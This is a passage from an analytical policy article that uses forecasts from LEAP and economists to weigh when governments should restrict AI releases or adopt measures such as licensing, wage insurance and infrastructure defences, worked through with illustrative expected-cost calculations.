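LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict a new AI system's public release for safety reasons. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030.

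The Forecasting Research Institute said the suspension of Anthropic's models didn't meet its criteria because it came after their release. GPT-5.6 is harder to judge because the government acted before the public release but did so through a request, which OpenAI accepted. The institute said it would watch whether events around that model met the criteria.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI already had dangerous abilities. Those who expected a late one thought that such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Events in June gave both sides some support. LEAP's survey closed on June 10, and its forecasts would probably be higher if the institute repeated the question now.

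### What economists and the public would do about jobs

Karger and colleagues also asked which policies people support as a response to AI's effects on the economy.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists much prefer retraining workers, which 71.8% support. Nearly three times as many favour a basic income as favour a job guarantee, even though the median economist expected a job guarantee to raise labour force participation and a basic income to lower it. They may doubt that guaranteed jobs would produce much of value, or worry that such jobs would keep people from better ones.

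The public may think a job is worth having even if it produces little. Better unemployment forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what work is for.

### Deciding when estimates differ a hundredfold

A government that doesn't know whether the risk is 0.2% or 20% still has to choose whether to act or wait. Suppose that a licensing system for the most capable models would cost $20 billion, that a large AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and that licensing would prevent a fifth of that damage. These numbers are invented. The table shows the total cost in each case.

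| | No large harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $20 billion | $8,020 billion |
| Wait | $0 | $10,000 billion |

If the harm never comes, acting wastes $20 billion. If it does come, acting saves $1,980 billion after paying for the system. With p as the probability of the harm, acting costs less on average when:

20 + p × 8,000 < p × 10,000

p > 20 / 2,000 = 1%

In general, a measure is worth taking if the probability of the harm is higher than the measure's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. For many measures, two people's estimates of the risk can differ a hundredfold and still both be above that threshold, or both below it.

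| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented | Threshold | Worthwhile at 0.2%? | Worthwhile at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and incident reports | $1 billion | 10% | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| Licensing | $20 billion | 20% | 1% | no | yes |
| A long halt to development | $1,500 billion | 50% | 30% | no | no |

With these numbers, the sceptic and the worrier disagree only about licensing. A policymaker who can't tell which of them is right could take a weighted average of their estimates. Giving the sceptic's 0.2% a weight of 95% and the worrier's 20% a weight of 5% produces about 1.2%, enough to justify licensing. This method should make a policymaker uneasy, because anyone with a high enough estimate could shape policy. The weights therefore have to be based on evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, and not just on a wish to accommodate both sides.

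The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the disaster killed every American, the usual value of $10 million per life would put the loss at about $3,400 trillion. The probability needed to justify a halt would then fall below 0.1%, so even the sceptic should support one if their 0.2% estimate were for that outcome. This conclusion assumes that a halt would halve the risk and cost only $1.5 trillion.

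### The case for precaution and the case for waiting

Waiting is often more attractive than the first table suggests, because a government can wait for a year and then decide again. Suppose the risk is 2%, spread evenly over twenty years. Putting off licensing for a year then gives up about $2 billion of expected protection:

2% / 20 × $2,000 billion = $2 billion

Waiting is better if research during that year has more than a 10% chance of showing that the danger is negligible, because that finding would prevent $20 billion of unnecessary spending.

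Precaution is more attractive if the government can't act quickly once the evidence arrives. Passing laws, training inspectors and going through the courts all take time. If setting up a licensing system takes three years, a government that waits for a clear warning may not have it ready before the disaster. Precaution is also more attractive for irreversible harms. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, although it can't recover some of the benefits lost in the meantime, including lives that AI could have saved.

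Those benefits could be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts LEAP's panel made in June and July 2026. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. With rapid progress, US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years instead of 85, and economic growth in rich countries would reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate.

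These forecasts can be roughly compared with the same panel's forecasts of catastrophe, in which rapid progress raises the risk of a global catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the increase means at least 32 million more expected deaths. If the yearly number of lives saved from the three diseases rises steadily from zero in 2026 to 1.15 million in 2050, about 14 million lives would be saved by then.

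By 2100, however, the panel's medians don't clearly favour either speed. The extra risk is 8 percentage points, or about 64 million expected deaths, while the lives saved would reach about 71 million if the yearly saving stayed at its 2050 level. Progress against cancer or heart disease would save more lives, and a catastrophe that killed far more than a tenth of humanity would raise the expected deaths.

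A restriction also wouldn't turn rapid progress into slow progress. Many of the forecasters doubted that medicines discovered by AI would soon do much against the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from existing treatments. A rule that delayed the release of a model skilled at hacking would barely affect those patients. A worldwide halt to AI research would put more of the benefits at risk.

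Withdrawing a model that people already use harms them more immediately than blocking a new release, which deprives them only of the improvement over the older model. LEAP's experts estimated that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, though a minority of heavy users raises that average.

Stratfor's objection that American restrictions help Chinese rivals also affects the threshold. If foreign developers would cause half of the damage that licensing was meant to prevent, licensing would prevent a tenth of the harm instead of a fifth, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 2%. The objection weakens the case for acting alone but is also a reason to seek an agreement with China.

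### Measures both sides can support

Some measures are useful at almost any plausible estimate of the risk. Tawil recommends better data on how AI affects work, because people who expect mass unemployment and people who expect gradual change can both use it. Research on young workers shows why such data is needed, since payroll records and a government survey differed widely on how much employment had fallen in jobs exposed to AI.

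He also proposes trials of practical training and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference if they take a lower-paid job. Karger and colleagues cite good evidence for the insurance from a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per person. A programme for workers displaced by AI might work less well if many occupations shrank at once, which is a good reason to begin with trials.

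Support that starts automatically would suit people who disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports on a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. People who expect AI to have little effect can support the bill because they expect it to cost very little, while those who expect mass layoffs would have a law in place before the layoffs begin. The bill is weaker against the kind of harm measured so far, because graduates who settle for jobs in shops don't raise the unemployment rate, and those who have never worked usually can't claim benefits.

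Banks, hospitals and power grids would benefit from stronger defences even if AI improved no further, because criminals already attack them. LEAP's forecasters thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes of a harm event. Warsh, who is optimistic about AI, said the Fed is paying particular attention to weaknesses in infrastructure because AI helps bad actors.

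Publishing the rules for reviewing new models would have almost no downside. Officials could tell developers which models need a review, how long it takes and how to appeal, and still keep the hacking tests secret. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and Ball, who served under Trump, both object that a voluntary programme has turned into licensing.
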